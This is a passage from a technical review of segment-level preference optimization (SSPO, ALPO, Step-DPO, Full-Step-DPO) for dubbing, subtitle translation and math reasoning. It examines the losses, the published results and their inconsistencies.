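Here $x$ includes the Chinese lines. Each term is an ordinary DPO loss that treats the prefix $p_i$ as the prompt and a single line as the whole response. Because the lines being compared share a prefix, the difference in prospects drops out of each segment margin. Each line also now has its own σ, and therefore its own weight.

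The loss depends on which version is better but not on how much better it is. If the log-ratios are the same, penalties of 0.04 and 0.35 produce the same loss as penalties of 0.04 and 0.13. The label also reflects only the line's own duration, not its effect on later lines. During training, the prefixes always contain the best-timed lines, whereas the finished model has to continue from whatever it wrote. A later version of the method reduces this mismatch by mixing other candidates into the prefix.

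### Keeping the lines in order

The model must keep copying each Chinese line before translating it, because even a translation of the right length is useless if it can't be matched to its line. The SSPO loss compares only the translations, so it doesn't directly reward the copying. When Cui and colleagues updated all the model's parameters with this loss, the model sometimes dropped lines or stopped producing usable output.

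They tried two remedies. One adds a penalty to the loss for every token at which the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model:

$$\lambda \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_t),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_t)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the text written up to step $t$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is 0.0001. Unlike the DPO term, this penalty compares the full distribution over possible next tokens, so it applies even when no preference is at stake. The other remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. LoRA limits how far the model can change, and it needs less memory.

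| Model and training | Valid lines, English | Penalty, English | Valid lines, Thai | Penalty, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, all parameters | 89.6% | 0.251 | 85.1% | 0.197 |
| Llama3.1-8B, token-level KL | 98.1% | 0.273 | 97.4% | 0.203 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 99.7% | 0.263 | 99.8% | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all parameters | 81.2% | 0.258 | 73.9% | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, token-level KL | 96.9% | 0.283 | 97.2% | 0.209 |
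| Qwen2.5-14B, LoRA | 99.8% | 0.272 | 99.7% | 0.198 |

Without either remedy, Qwen lost about a quarter of its Thai lines. The timing of the remaining lines was usually a little better than with LoRA, but for a dubbing studio that doesn't make up for the missing lines. Cui and colleagues recommend LoRA, and the penalties in their main results are from LoRA.

The strength of training involves the same trade-off. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, which improved the timing but occasionally broke the format, so the final value was 0.5. Training on more lines also improved the timing until the share of valid lines dropped sharply, so training stopped at about 10,000 lines.

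### Results

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues compare SSPO with DPO and PPO on two base models. They trained DPO with the standard whole-sequence loss on two kinds of response pairs. For the first kind, the model samples complete 35-line responses, and the ones with the lowest and highest total penalty form the pair. For the second, the model builds each response line by line in a separate pass, sampling 20 candidates for each line. One pass continues from the best-timed candidate each time, and the other from the worst-timed. The two passes take twice as much computation as SSPO's sampling, which needs only one.

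PPO, by contrast, gives credit line by line without needing a pair. The model translates each line once and receives the negative of the penalty as a reward. A second network estimates the reward still to come from each prefix. The update for a line depends on its reward plus the change in this estimate, adjusted by similar terms for the lines that follow.

The table shows the average penalty on four series that the models had not seen in training.

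| Training | GLM-4-9B, English | GLM-4-9B, Thai | Qwen2.5-14B, English | Qwen2.5-14B, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.423 | 0.362 |
| DPO, complete responses | 0.432 | 0.358 | 0.408 | 0.369 |
| DPO, line-by-line sampling | 0.431 | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.373 |
| PPO | 0.323 | 0.301 | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| SSPO | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.272 | 0.198 |

SSPO reduced the penalty by 29% to 45%. PPO achieved 56% to 76% of that reduction, and DPO almost none. The professional translations have penalties of 0.501 in English and 0.489 in Thai, while GPT-4o, when instructed to match the durations, had penalties of 0.417 and 0.318. SSPO also helped with Spanish, where the gap in length is wider. For Qwen, the penalty fell from 1.320 to 0.644 from Chinese into Spanish, and from 0.622 to 0.447 from Spanish into Chinese, where the model has to make its lines longer.

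The 0.408 reported for Qwen's English lines after DPO on complete responses, which would be a small improvement on the supervised model's 0.423, conflicts with other numbers in the same table. Of these lines, 54.0% were too long, by 0.508 seconds on average, and 25.4% were too short, by 0.376 seconds. Because the penalty for long lines curves upwards, their average penalty can't be lower than the penalty at their average overrun. The long lines therefore contribute at least $0.540 \times (e^{0.508} - 1) = 0.357$ and the short ones 0.096, for a total of at least 0.453, which is worse than the supervised model's score.

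The same check gives at least 0.441 for DPO with line-by-line sampling, 0.322 for PPO and 0.281 for SSPO, all above the published values. The other figures in the comparison pass. Despite the problem with the four that fail, the methods rank in a similar order when compared directly on duration. When only lines that miss by more than a tenth of a second are counted, the error per line is 0.33 seconds after supervised training, 0.37 and 0.36 after the two DPO runs, 0.29 after PPO and 0.26 after SSPO.

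#### More lines that are too short

SSPO did not bring most lines to the right length. For Qwen, the lines divide as follows, with a tolerance of a tenth of a second:

| | Too long | Too short | Within 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, supervised only | 59.8% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| English, SSPO | 40.6% | 34.4% | 24.9% |
| Thai, supervised only | 55.4% | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| Thai, SSPO | 25.3% | 38.6% | 36.1% |

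The share of English lines that were too long fell by 19 points, but the share with the right length rose by only 5, while the share that were too short rose by 14. In Thai, lines that were too short became more common than lines that were too long. The model learned to write shorter lines in general, but learned less reliably how short each line should be. The penalty encourages this to some extent because it is lower for lines that are too short than for lines that are too long, although the difference is small for errors of a third of a second.

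In one of the paper's examples, the original Chinese line lasts 1.52 seconds. The supervised model translated it as "Do you still remember what the Spirit King told you?", which takes 2.37 seconds. After SSPO, the model wrote "Do you remember what the Spirit King said?", which takes 1.97 seconds and loses little of the meaning. In another example, the line needed to be longer, and SSPO changed "Do you like Chinese food?" to "Is Chinese cuisine palatable to you?", which fits the timing better but is not how most people talk.

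Human evaluators compared translations from Chinese into English and from Spanish into Chinese. In each comparison, they read 200 extracts of 20 lines and marked one translation as better or both as equal. From Chinese into English, SSPO lost to the supervised version of the same model slightly more often than it won. This was true for both base models on accuracy, naturalness, vividness and overall quality. With Qwen, for instance, SSPO won on accuracy in 23% of the extracts, tied in 48% and lost in 29%. From Spanish into Chinese, it did slightly better than the supervised version in seven of the eight comparisons. Cui and colleagues explain that shortening a line discards information, while lengthening one leaves room for more.

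The pattern fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak. Eight evaluators shared 64 rating tasks, one for each comparison on each criterion, so each figure reflects only one person's judgment. A difference like 23% to 29% on 200 extracts could easily be chance, though chance is less likely to explain why all eight English comparisons went the same way. No one rated the translations from Chinese into Thai or Spanish. SSPO shortened lines the most in Spanish, so one would expect the largest loss of quality there.

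#### A bound that isn't one

Cui and colleagues also estimate how low the penalty could go. A line may have no good translation that fits its length exactly, so they average the penalties of the preferred versions in their sampled data. They call this average the "alignment bound" and describe it as a limit that a model can't reach. It is 0.220 for English and 0.203 for Thai.

Yet Qwen scored 0.198 in Thai after SSPO. It also beat the bound from Chinese into Spanish, with 0.644 against 0.654, and all three base models beat the bound of 0.466 from Spanish into Chinese. This is possible because the bound is only the average result of picking the best of about 20 attempts by the supervised model. Training changes what the model writes, so it can produce well-timed wordings that the supervised model rarely would. The trained model's lines also don't have to pass the quality filter that removed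 a fifth of the candidates.

In Thai, the trained model has a slightly lower average penalty than the bound because fewer of its lines are too long. The share is 25%, compared with 40% of the preferred translations behind the bound. The model matches the original length less often, with 36% of its lines within a tenth of a second of the original, compared with half of the preferred translations. The bound is better understood as a benchmark for picking the best of several samples than as a limit.

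### Which difference made DPO fail?

Cui and colleagues conclude from the comparison that each line needs its own sampling and its own loss. The two DPO runs help to exclude one explanation. When complete responses are compared, the winner contains many lines worse than the loser's. Under the same simple assumptions that gave 55% correct labels for two random sets of 35 lines, choosing the best and worst of 20 responses raises the figure to about 67%, which would still leave a third of the lines with the wrong label.

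Line-by-line sampling removes nearly all of these errors, because it builds the preferred response from the best-timed candidates and the dispreferred response from the worst-timed ones. DPO still did no better on these pairs, for either model or either language, though it should have done much better if wrong labels were the main problem.

That leaves the loss and the prefix, and SSPO changes both. The line-by-line DPO run has one σ for all 35 lines, and it compares a line that follows well-timed lines with one that follows badly timed lines. SSPO has one σ per line and one prefix for both versions. Two further runs would separate these effects:

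| | One loss term for all lines | One loss term per line |
|---|---|---|
| Each version after its own prefix | DPO, line-by-line: 0.408 | not tested |
| Both versions after a shared prefix | not tested | SSPO: 0.272 |

The figures are the published penalties for Qwen in English. The dubbing paper includes neither the top-right run nor the bottom-left one. The top-right run, which is the important one, would use the existing line-by-line response pairs but give each pair of matching lines its own loss, with each line still following its own prefix. If it performed as well as SSPO, separate losses would explain the improvement, and a shared prefix would be unnecessary for this task. If it failed as DPO did, the likely cause would be the unfair comparison of lines that follow different prefixes. The bottom-left run would sum the margins of SSPO's pairs inside a single σ.

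There is good reason to suspect the single σ, because the shared weight shrinks as the lines' margins add up. Once all 35 lines have a modest margin of 0.2, the shared weight is 0.0009 and training on that pair has practically stopped, whereas a separate loss for each line would still give it a weight of 0.45. Correct labels make this worse, because all the lines push the total in the same direction. A smaller β would let DPO keep learning from the pair for longer, but Cui and colleagues report results for different values of β only for SSPO.

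The different prefixes could also do harm. In the line-by-line pairs, DPO lowers the probability of a badly timed line 20 only after 19 other badly timed lines, so the model may learn little about what to avoid after 19 well-timed ones. In principle, whole-sequence DPO can learn to assign credit correctly from many overlapping comparisons, but one pair for each of 600 prompts provides few of them. The prefix matters more if the length of earlier lines strongly affects the length of later ones, which the experiments do not measure.

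#### Other things that may have changed

The SSPO and DPO runs may also differ in which lines they train on. A filter limits SSPO to about half the lines, but Cui and colleagues don't say whether they applied it to DPO. Their pseudocode for DPO doesn't include the filter, but this is weak evidence because their pseudocode for SSPO doesn't either, and only the main text describes it. The standard DPO loss covers the complete response, so lines like "Good morning" would have stayed in unless the researchers masked them.

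A filter of this kind can make a large difference. When Cui and colleagues removed a similar filter from their later work on vivid subtitles and changed nothing else, the vividness score from English into Chinese fell from 76.6 to 70.2. The supervised model scored 59.2, so the filter accounted for over a third of the gain on that task. Since the unfiltered version still gained 11 points, a missing filter could explain part of DPO's poor result in dubbing but probably not all of it.

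The amount of training may have differed too. SSPO used batches of 64 lines, so four passes through 10,000 lines is about 625 updates. DPO had around 600 response pairs if it used the same prompts, and with batches of 64 pairs, four passes would be fewer than 40 updates. Cui and colleagues say they kept settings consistent across experiments, but a batch of 64 lines has no obvious equivalent when the unit is a whole response. GLM's timing is almost identical before and after DPO on every measure in both languages. This would be expected if training barely changed the model, whether because there were too few updates or because the shared weight vanished too soon.

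PPO improves timing without directly comparing two versions of a line, so giving competing lines a shared prefix is not the only way to improve it. PPO still corrects for the prefix by comparing each result with an estimate of what to expect from that prefix. It also samples new translations from the improving model during training, while SSPO and DPO use a fixed dataset from the supervised model. Its results therefore support giving feedback on each line, but they can't replace the missing test.

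Ordinary DPO can improve timing when a response consists of a single utterance. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it in *X-Dubbing* to train a model that translates French speech into English in single clips of 2 to 10 seconds. They discarded candidate translations with the wrong number of pauses, then scored the rest on speaking rate, translation quality and the match with the speaker's lips. They preferred one candidate to another only if it was at least as good on every score and better on at least one. DPO on 7,752 such pairs raised the share of clips whose speech lasted within 20% of the original from 94.1% to 97.1%. The correlation between the original and translated speaking rates rose from 0.577 to 0.617, although the pauses matched slightly less well.

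With only one segment, whole-sequence DPO and SSPO have the same loss and both versions follow the same prompt, so the problems with 35 lines don't arise. DPO therefore probably didn't fail in the subtitle experiment because it can't learn about duration. The comparison is loose, because Choi and colleagues used a different model and language pair, and their speech synthesiser already fits its output to the length of the original clip. The synthesiser probably accounts for much of the 94.1%, which left the translator little to improve.

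## Subtitle lines chosen for vividness

In 2026 Cui and colleagues turned from duration to vividness with Adaptive Local Preference Optimization (ALPO). Like SSPO, ALPO samples line by line and computes a separate loss for each line. SSPO uses a speech synthesiser to time each line, but no instrument measures how well a line is written, so ALPO uses a language model to rate the translations instead.

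A vivid translation conveys the emotion and tone of the original, even if it takes some liberty with the words. One Chinese line literally means that a woman must have three heads and six arms, an idiom for extraordinary powers. GPT-4o translated it word for word. The professional translator's version was hardly better: "I'm sure she has many arms and legs." The model trained with ALPO produced "She must be a superwoman."

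### From 15 candidates to one pair

The supervised model samples 15 translations of each line. The procedure removes duplicates and can add a professional translation to the candidates where one exists. The language model Qwen3-14B then rates each candidate from 0 to 100. Its instructions weight accuracy at 30%, natural speech at 30% and expressive power at 40%, but these weights are only guidance, and no formula combines separate scores.

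The line about history repeating itself, which illustrated the timing penalty, appears here too. The version that begins "History often echoes" received the highest rating, 92. SSPO had made a nearly identical sentence the dispreferred version because it takes too long to say.

ALPO picks the preferred translation at random from the three highest-rated candidates. The dispreferred one is the third-lowest rated, because a comparison with the worst candidate would be too easy to teach the model much. The preferred translation is then added to the prefix, and the model samples the next line.

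These rules overlap when a line has few candidates. With only four, the third from the bottom is also the second best, so the "preferred" translation can be rated lower than the rejected one. As we'll see, the way ALPO sets β happens to correct this.

### Which lines count, and how much

The loss has the same form as SSPO's, with three additions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, \delta_i \log \sigma\big( \beta_i\,[\rho(y_i^w \mid p_i) - \rho(y_i^l \mid p_i)] \big).$$

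The gate $g_i$ is 0 if a line has three or fewer distinct candidates, or if the highest and lowest ratings are at most 5 points apart. Otherwise it is 1. The gate is much like SSPO's filter for lines such as "Good morning".

The weight $\delta_i$ is the line's number of distinct candidates divided by the total across all lines in the prompt. Cui and colleagues reason that a line with many possible translations has more room for improvement. Suppose a prompt has three lines with 3, 12 and 10 distinct candidates. The gate drops the first, and the other two get weights of 12/25 = 0.48 and 10/25 = 0.40.

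Finally, $\beta_i$ is the difference in rating between the preferred and the dispreferred translation, divided by the largest such difference in the prompt. If the differences for the two remaining lines are 20 and 5 points, their β values are 1 and 0.25. Unlike SSPO's loss, this loss depends on how much better one version is. When the "preferred" translation has the lower rating, β is negative, which reverses the comparison and pushes the model towards the higher-rated version.

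However, a larger β doesn't always produce a stronger update. Leaving aside $\delta_i$, the strength of the update is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. At the start, when $d$ is 0, the strength is 0.5 for the line with β = 1 and 0.125 for the line with β = 0.25. But the first line's loss flattens sooner. Once $d$ passes about 2.3 for both lines, the line with β = 0.25, whose translations differ less in quality, gets the stronger update. Long training could therefore separate nearly equal translations more than clearly unequal ones. ALPO goes through its data only once, which limits this effect.

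### Training on imperfect prefixes

SSPO trains only on prefixes of well-timed lines, which differ from the prefixes a deployed model writes. ALPO reduces this mismatch, known as exposure bias, with scheduled prefix mixing. For each earlier line, the prefix contains the preferred translation with probability λ and otherwise a translation drawn from that line's candidates, and λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 during training.

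These values are so low that a prefix of only preferred lines almost never occurs. Of the 34 lines before line 35, mixing deliberately fills only about 7 with the preferred translation at the start of training and about 20 at the end. The theoretical appendix nevertheless says the comparisons take place after "the same preferred prefix". It argues that training should use the prefixes that will occur most often once the model is trained, and that these will consist mainly of preferred lines. This is a good reason to raise λ as the model improves, but it doesn't show that a fair comparison requires a preferred prefix.

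Comparing two versions is fair as long as they share a prefix, because both then start from the same continuation value, however bad the prefix is. The choice of prefix still matters because it determines the situations in which the model learns to write.

The experiments fit this account. From English into Chinese, the vividness score was 59.2 after supervised training, 73.4 with ALPO using only preferred prefixes, and 76.6 with ALPO using mixed prefixes. ALPO without mixing gave about four fifths of the total improvement. Cui and colleagues did not test a constant λ. They also did not test prefixes written by the model as it trains, which would match deployment even more closely.

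Mixing can also put a line after a prefix it doesn't fit, because the model samples the candidates for a line after one prefix and the loss scores them after another. In the scene with the incense, "to calm his nerves." works only because the line before it ends without a full stop. If mixing replaces that earlier line with a version that completes the sentence, both candidates for the next line may be fragments. The comparison between them is still fair, but training raises the probability of a line that doesn't fit its prefix.

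### How well a model judges single lines

Cui and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B could replace human judges by having it rate ten translations of each of 500 lines in four language directions. They compared its ranking with those of human evaluators and three larger language models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was at least 0.82 in every direction.

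That is high agreement, but the test was easier than judging candidates during training. The ten translations came from ten sources, including professional translators, Google Translate and GPT-5, and they probably differed a lot in style and quality. During training, nearly all the candidates for a line come from one model, and no one measured how well Qwen3-14B agrees with people on those candidates. ALPO needs only a rough ranking, since it takes one candidate from near the top and one from near the bottom, but a gap of 6 points is enough for a line to pass the gate.

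The human evaluators were also not ideal. They were translation students whose native language was Chinese, and in three of the four directions they rated text in English, German or Thai. German and Thai had two raters each. When language models did the rating, the researchers shuffled the order of the translations four times and averaged the ratings. They recommend the same precaution to developers who use ALPO.

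A more basic limit is that the judge's prompt includes the neighbouring lines in the original language but not their translations. The judge can assess whether a line suits the scene, but not whether it is consistent with what the model has already written. It would not penalise a translation for using "the General" after thirty lines of "Grand Marshal". The formal objective in the appendix has the same limitation, because it adds up one reward per line, and each reward depends only on the source line and its translation. The ratings can, however, be safely reused after a mixed prefix, because they don't depend on the translated prefix.

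### Results

In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Instant rated 2,000 extracts of 35 lines in each of six translation directions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ALPO had the highest average vividness in all six, ahead of GPT-5 Thinking and the professional translators. Its accuracy also rose, and for English into Chinese it went from 86.4 to 90.6.

The improvement doesn't depend on a single judge. For Korean-to-Chinese translation, vividness scores from the three judges rose by 14, 20 and 15 points after ALPO. Accuracy in the same direction, measured by XCOMET, a specialised model for evaluating translations, also rose from 72.9 to 76.0.

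An appendix compares ALPO with the same kinds of DPO and PPO runs as in the dubbing experiment. These are the vividness scores:

| Training | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 59.2 | 54.9 |
| DPO, complete responses | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| DPO, line-by-line sampling | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| PPO | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| ALPO | 76.6 | 81.6 |

Whole-sequence DPO barely changed the timing of dubbed lines, but it does make subtitles more vivid. With line-by-line sampling, it achieved over half of ALPO's improvement in both directions. It did much better than DPO trained on complete responses, which uses the same loss, so cleaner pairs helped on this task. Vividness may suit whole-sequence training because it is a general style, so a label on 35 lines applies to each in much the same way, whereas the right duration differs from line to line. This can't be the whole explanation,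 because much of what SSPO learned in dubbing was to write shorter lines, and DPO didn't learn that either.

The published formula for PPO subtracts the vividness rating, which would train the model to write dull lines. The minus sign was correct for dubbing, where the rating was a penalty. Since PPO made the translations more vivid, the error is probably only in the formula. Two token-level variants of DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO, scored 64.0 and 65.9 on English-to-Chinese translation, below ordinary DPO with the same sampling.

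#### The gate matters most

Cui and colleagues also removed ALPO's additions, with these effects on vividness:

| Version | English to Chinese | Chinese to Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Full ALPO | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| Fixed β of 0.5 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| No prefix mixing | 73.4 | 71.6 |
| No weighting by number of candidates | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| No gate | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Neither gate nor weighting | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| Supervised only | 59.2 | 66.0 |

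The gate has the largest effect of any single part of ALPO. Without the gate and the weighting, ALPO keeps a separate loss for each line and a shared prefix, but it scores 67.4 from English into Chinese, slightly below the 69.4 of whole-sequence DPO with line-by-line sampling. The published procedure for that DPO run has no gate either. On this evidence, separate losses and a shared prefix were not enough to beat DPO, and most of ALPO's lead came from choosing which lines to train on.

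This comparison has weaknesses. Each score appears to come from a single run, so a difference of 2 points may mean little, and Cui and colleagues don't say how many updates DPO received. Removing the gate may also hurt a per-line loss more than it would hurt DPO, because every badly labelled line has its own term in the per-line loss. The paper doesn't include a run of whole-sequence DPO that leaves the uninformative lines out of the sum, which would help settle the matter. It also doesn't include a run with separate losses and different prefixes, which is the important missing test in dubbing.

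The exact form of the loss seems to matter less. The researchers replaced the DPO loss inside ALPO with two others, SimPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scores each candidate relative to the others in its group, so it doesn't need pairs.

| Loss inside ALPO | Vividness, English to German | Vividness, English to Chinese | Vividness, Chinese to English |
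|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.8 | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| SimPO | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 77.1 | 81.3 |

All three are far above the supervised model. What they have in common is that the model learns from ratings of single lines.

A simplified ALPO, with the gate but without the weights or the changing β, also worked on conversations in which language models pursue social goals such as persuading someone. GPT-4o located the first faulty turn, decided which turns were important and chose a better and a worse reply from five. When the model talked to a copy of itself, ALPO raised its goal score from 7.81 to 8.41. DPO reached 7.95, and SDPO, which compares selected stretches of dialogue, reached 8.56. With GPT-4o as the partner, ALPO scored 8.21 and SDPO 8.13. The figures for the other methods come from the paper that introduced SDPO, so small gaps may be due to differences in setup.

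### When the judges are also language models

Qwen3-14B selects the training data and three other models grade the result. This is better than using one model for both, but all four may share a taste for a certain kind of writing. The human comparisons provide some check. Evaluators read 400 extracts of 20 lines and marked the ALPO translation as more vivid, equally vivid or less vivid than another:

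| ALPO compared with | English to Chinese: win / tie / loss | Chinese to Thai: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38 / 41 / 21 | 39 / 42 / 19 |
| GPT-4o | 29 / 51 / 20 | 36 / 37 / 27 |
| Professional translation | 32 / 42 / 26 | 32 / 39 / 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 / 58 / 20 | 28 / 50 / 22 |

Human evaluators confirmed that ALPO improved on the supervised model, but its lead over the strongest competitors is doubtful. From English into Chinese, the language models rated ALPO 5.8 points above DeepSeek-R1, while the human result was 22% to 20%, effectively a tie. In Thai, the language models rated the professional and supervised translations almost equally, at 66.3 and 66.0. If those ratings were accurate, ALPO should have beaten both by a similar margin, but human evaluators found it clearly better only than the supervised version. Eight evaluators shared 32 rating tasks, so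 here too each figure reflects one person's judgment.

Human translators can also use information the models never receive. In one example, the line "Nature has made us intolerant to change" refers to human nature. The professional translator had the video and translated the line correctly, while GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the ALPO model all chose Chinese words for the natural world. A judge that reads only the text cannot check which translation is correct.

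With longer training, vividness kept rising, though more and more slowly, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Cui and colleagues report pronounced hallucination, with translations containing things the original did not, so they stopped after 75 updates. The paper equates this with 7,000 prompts, but its settings define a batch as 96 lines, so 75 updates would cover about 7,000 lines, or some 200 prompts.

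The instructions for the final vividness rating tell judges to ignore accuracy, so an invented detail that adds drama can raise the score. Even the finished ALPO model exaggerates a little. When a woman says she "would have gone overboard" if a man hadn't saved her, the model's Chinese subtitle says she nearly died at sea. Viewers may well prefer that, but the vividness score alone would give a developer no reason to stop training.

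In related work on reinforcement learning, Li, Yu and colleagues found in *RIVAL* that RLHF performed unexpectedly badly on colloquial subtitle translation. They attribute this to the reward model staying fixed while the translation model's output becomes less like the text the reward model was trained on, and they propose adversarial training as a remedy.

ALPO avoids part of this problem because Qwen3-14B rates only candidates generated before preference training. But DPO can lower the probability of both versions of a line and shift it to wordings that the judge has never rated. This could cause the hallucinations, although Cui and colleagues don't test it. Sampling and rating new candidates from the partly trained model would show whether the judge rates lines with invented details lower or higher.

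## Mathematical solutions corrected at the first wrong step

One wrong step in a mathematical solution usually makes the final answer wrong, however good the other steps are. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) therefore train on a single step of each failed solution. They find the first wrong step, have the model write a correct one after the same earlier steps, and compare the two versions of that step.

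### An error in step 3

Suppose a model has to work out the change from €50 after someone buys 4 pens at €3 each and 6 notebooks at €5 each. The answer is €8, but the model adds the two costs wrongly:

| Step | Wrong solution | Whole-sequence DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. | lowers | shared prefix |
| 2 | The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30. | lowers | shared prefix |
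| 3 | Together they cost 12 + 30 = 32. | lowers | lowers |
| 4 | The change is 50 − 32 = 18. | lowers | leaves out |

Whole-sequence DPO needs a complete correct solution to compare with this one. Another sample might subtract the cost of the notebooks first, which leaves 20, and then subtract 12 for the pens. Training would raise the probability of every step in that solution and lower the probability of all four steps above, including the two correct ones. Given steps 1 and 2, Step-DPO raises only the probability of "Together they cost 12 + 30 = 42" and lowers only that of the version that ends in 32. The other steps may still become more or less likely because they depend on the same model parameters, but the loss doesn't directly train the model to change their probabilities.

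If the correct solution happened to begin with the same two sentences, whole-sequence DPO would leave those alone too, since their margin would be zero. But it would still lower the probability of step 4, "50 − 32 = 18", which is a correct subtraction given a total of 32, and this teaches the model to subtract badly. This is a good reason to leave the later steps out of the loss. Lai and colleagues focus on the earlier steps, arguing that most wrong solutions start correctly, so rejecting them as a whole also penalises sound reasoning.

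### Finding and replacing the step

To build the training data, Lai and colleagues prompt the model to solve problems with known answers in numbered steps, and they keep the solutions with a wrong final answer. A person or GPT-4 then checks each solution step by step and stops at the first error, in step $k$. The model writes several new continuations from the problem and the $k-1$ correct steps. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the preferred version of step $k$. A right answer can follow a wrong step, so a person or GPT-4 may also filter out preferred steps that are wrong.

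The loss for one pair is the same as one line's term in SSPO. The shared prefix is the problem and the $k-1$ correct steps, and the loss compares the two versions of step $k$.

In one example, the model has to find the smallest positive number that differs from −2505 by a multiple of 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30, but the correct sum is 15. The preferred step instead divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to reach 3. The two steps differ in method and length as well as correctness, and the loss favors the preferred step on all three. The model needs many pairs to learn that correctness is what the preferred steps have in common.

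Unlike SSPO's label, this one partly accounts for what comes later, because a preferred step has led to the right answer at least once. One success is weak evidence, since a step that succeeds one time in ten can pass. *GPO* (2025) proves that with better labels, where preferences between two versions of a step follow their advantage over the expected outcome, per-step DPO has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

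*Self-Explore* (2024), which appeared two months before Step-DPO, also rejects only the first bad step. It finds that step without GPT-4, by looking for the point after which none of the model's sampled completions is correct. Its preferred text is a whole correct completion, so it compares one step with the rest of a solution.

### The results of 2024

Lai and colleagues made about 10,000 pairs and trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tested them on MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 easier word problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for most of their models:

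| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-57B | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

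The gains are small. Sampling error on MATH is about 0.7 points for each score, so a one-point gain for a single model could be partly luck, but all the models improved. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B's gain of 0.3 points amounts to four problems.

Lai and colleagues point out that the last model in the table beat GPT-4-1106, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it had already beaten all three on MATH before Step-DPO, and on GSM8K it stayed a point behind Claude 3 Opus. These scores are now dated. By early 2026, the far smaller Qwen3-4B scored 82.5% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, before any further training.

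The comparison with whole-sequence DPO used 5,000 pairs. DPO raised Qwen2-7B's MATH score by 0.2 points, and Step-DPO raised it by 1.0. For Qwen2-72B, the gains were 0.8 points with DPO and 2.4 with Step-DPO. Like SSPO, Step-DPO changes two things at once. The competing versions share a prefix, and the loss covers a single step. Running whole-sequence DPO on two complete continuations from the same correct steps would help separate these effects, since that run would differ from Step-DPO only by including the later steps.

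Lai and colleagues also compared corrections written by GPT-4 with the model's own. Qwen2-7B reached 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% with its own, against 54.8% without Step-DPO. They attribute the smaller gain from GPT-4's corrections to the low probability that the model gives to GPT-4's wording. DPO rewards relative change. If a step's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-ratio rises by 4.6, but the model still almost never writes that step. The explanation is plausible, but the two sources of corrections differ by 35 problems in a single run.

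### Training on every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores most of each solution. Their method goes back to pairs of complete solutions and gives every step its own weight in the gradient. The weights come from a process reward model, a model that scores single steps. If step $i$ has a score of $r_i$, between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}},$$

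depending on whether it belongs to the preferred or the dispreferred solution. Training thus raises the best steps of the correct solution most and lowers the worst steps of the wrong one most. Each step keeps its own prefix, and the pair still has a single σ, so Full-Step-DPO gives up the like-for-like comparison.

Xu and colleagues train the scorer by labeling every step with the correctness of the final answer, which avoids generating extra continuations from each step. In the shopping example, this marks steps 1 and 2 as wrong. With 32 solutions per problem, the same steps should also appear in correct solutions, so the scorer can learn roughly how often they lead to the right answer. More careful labels, based on extra continuations, changed accuracy by only about one point, though that test measured only how well the scorer chose among complete solutions.

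Here are the MATH scores:

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

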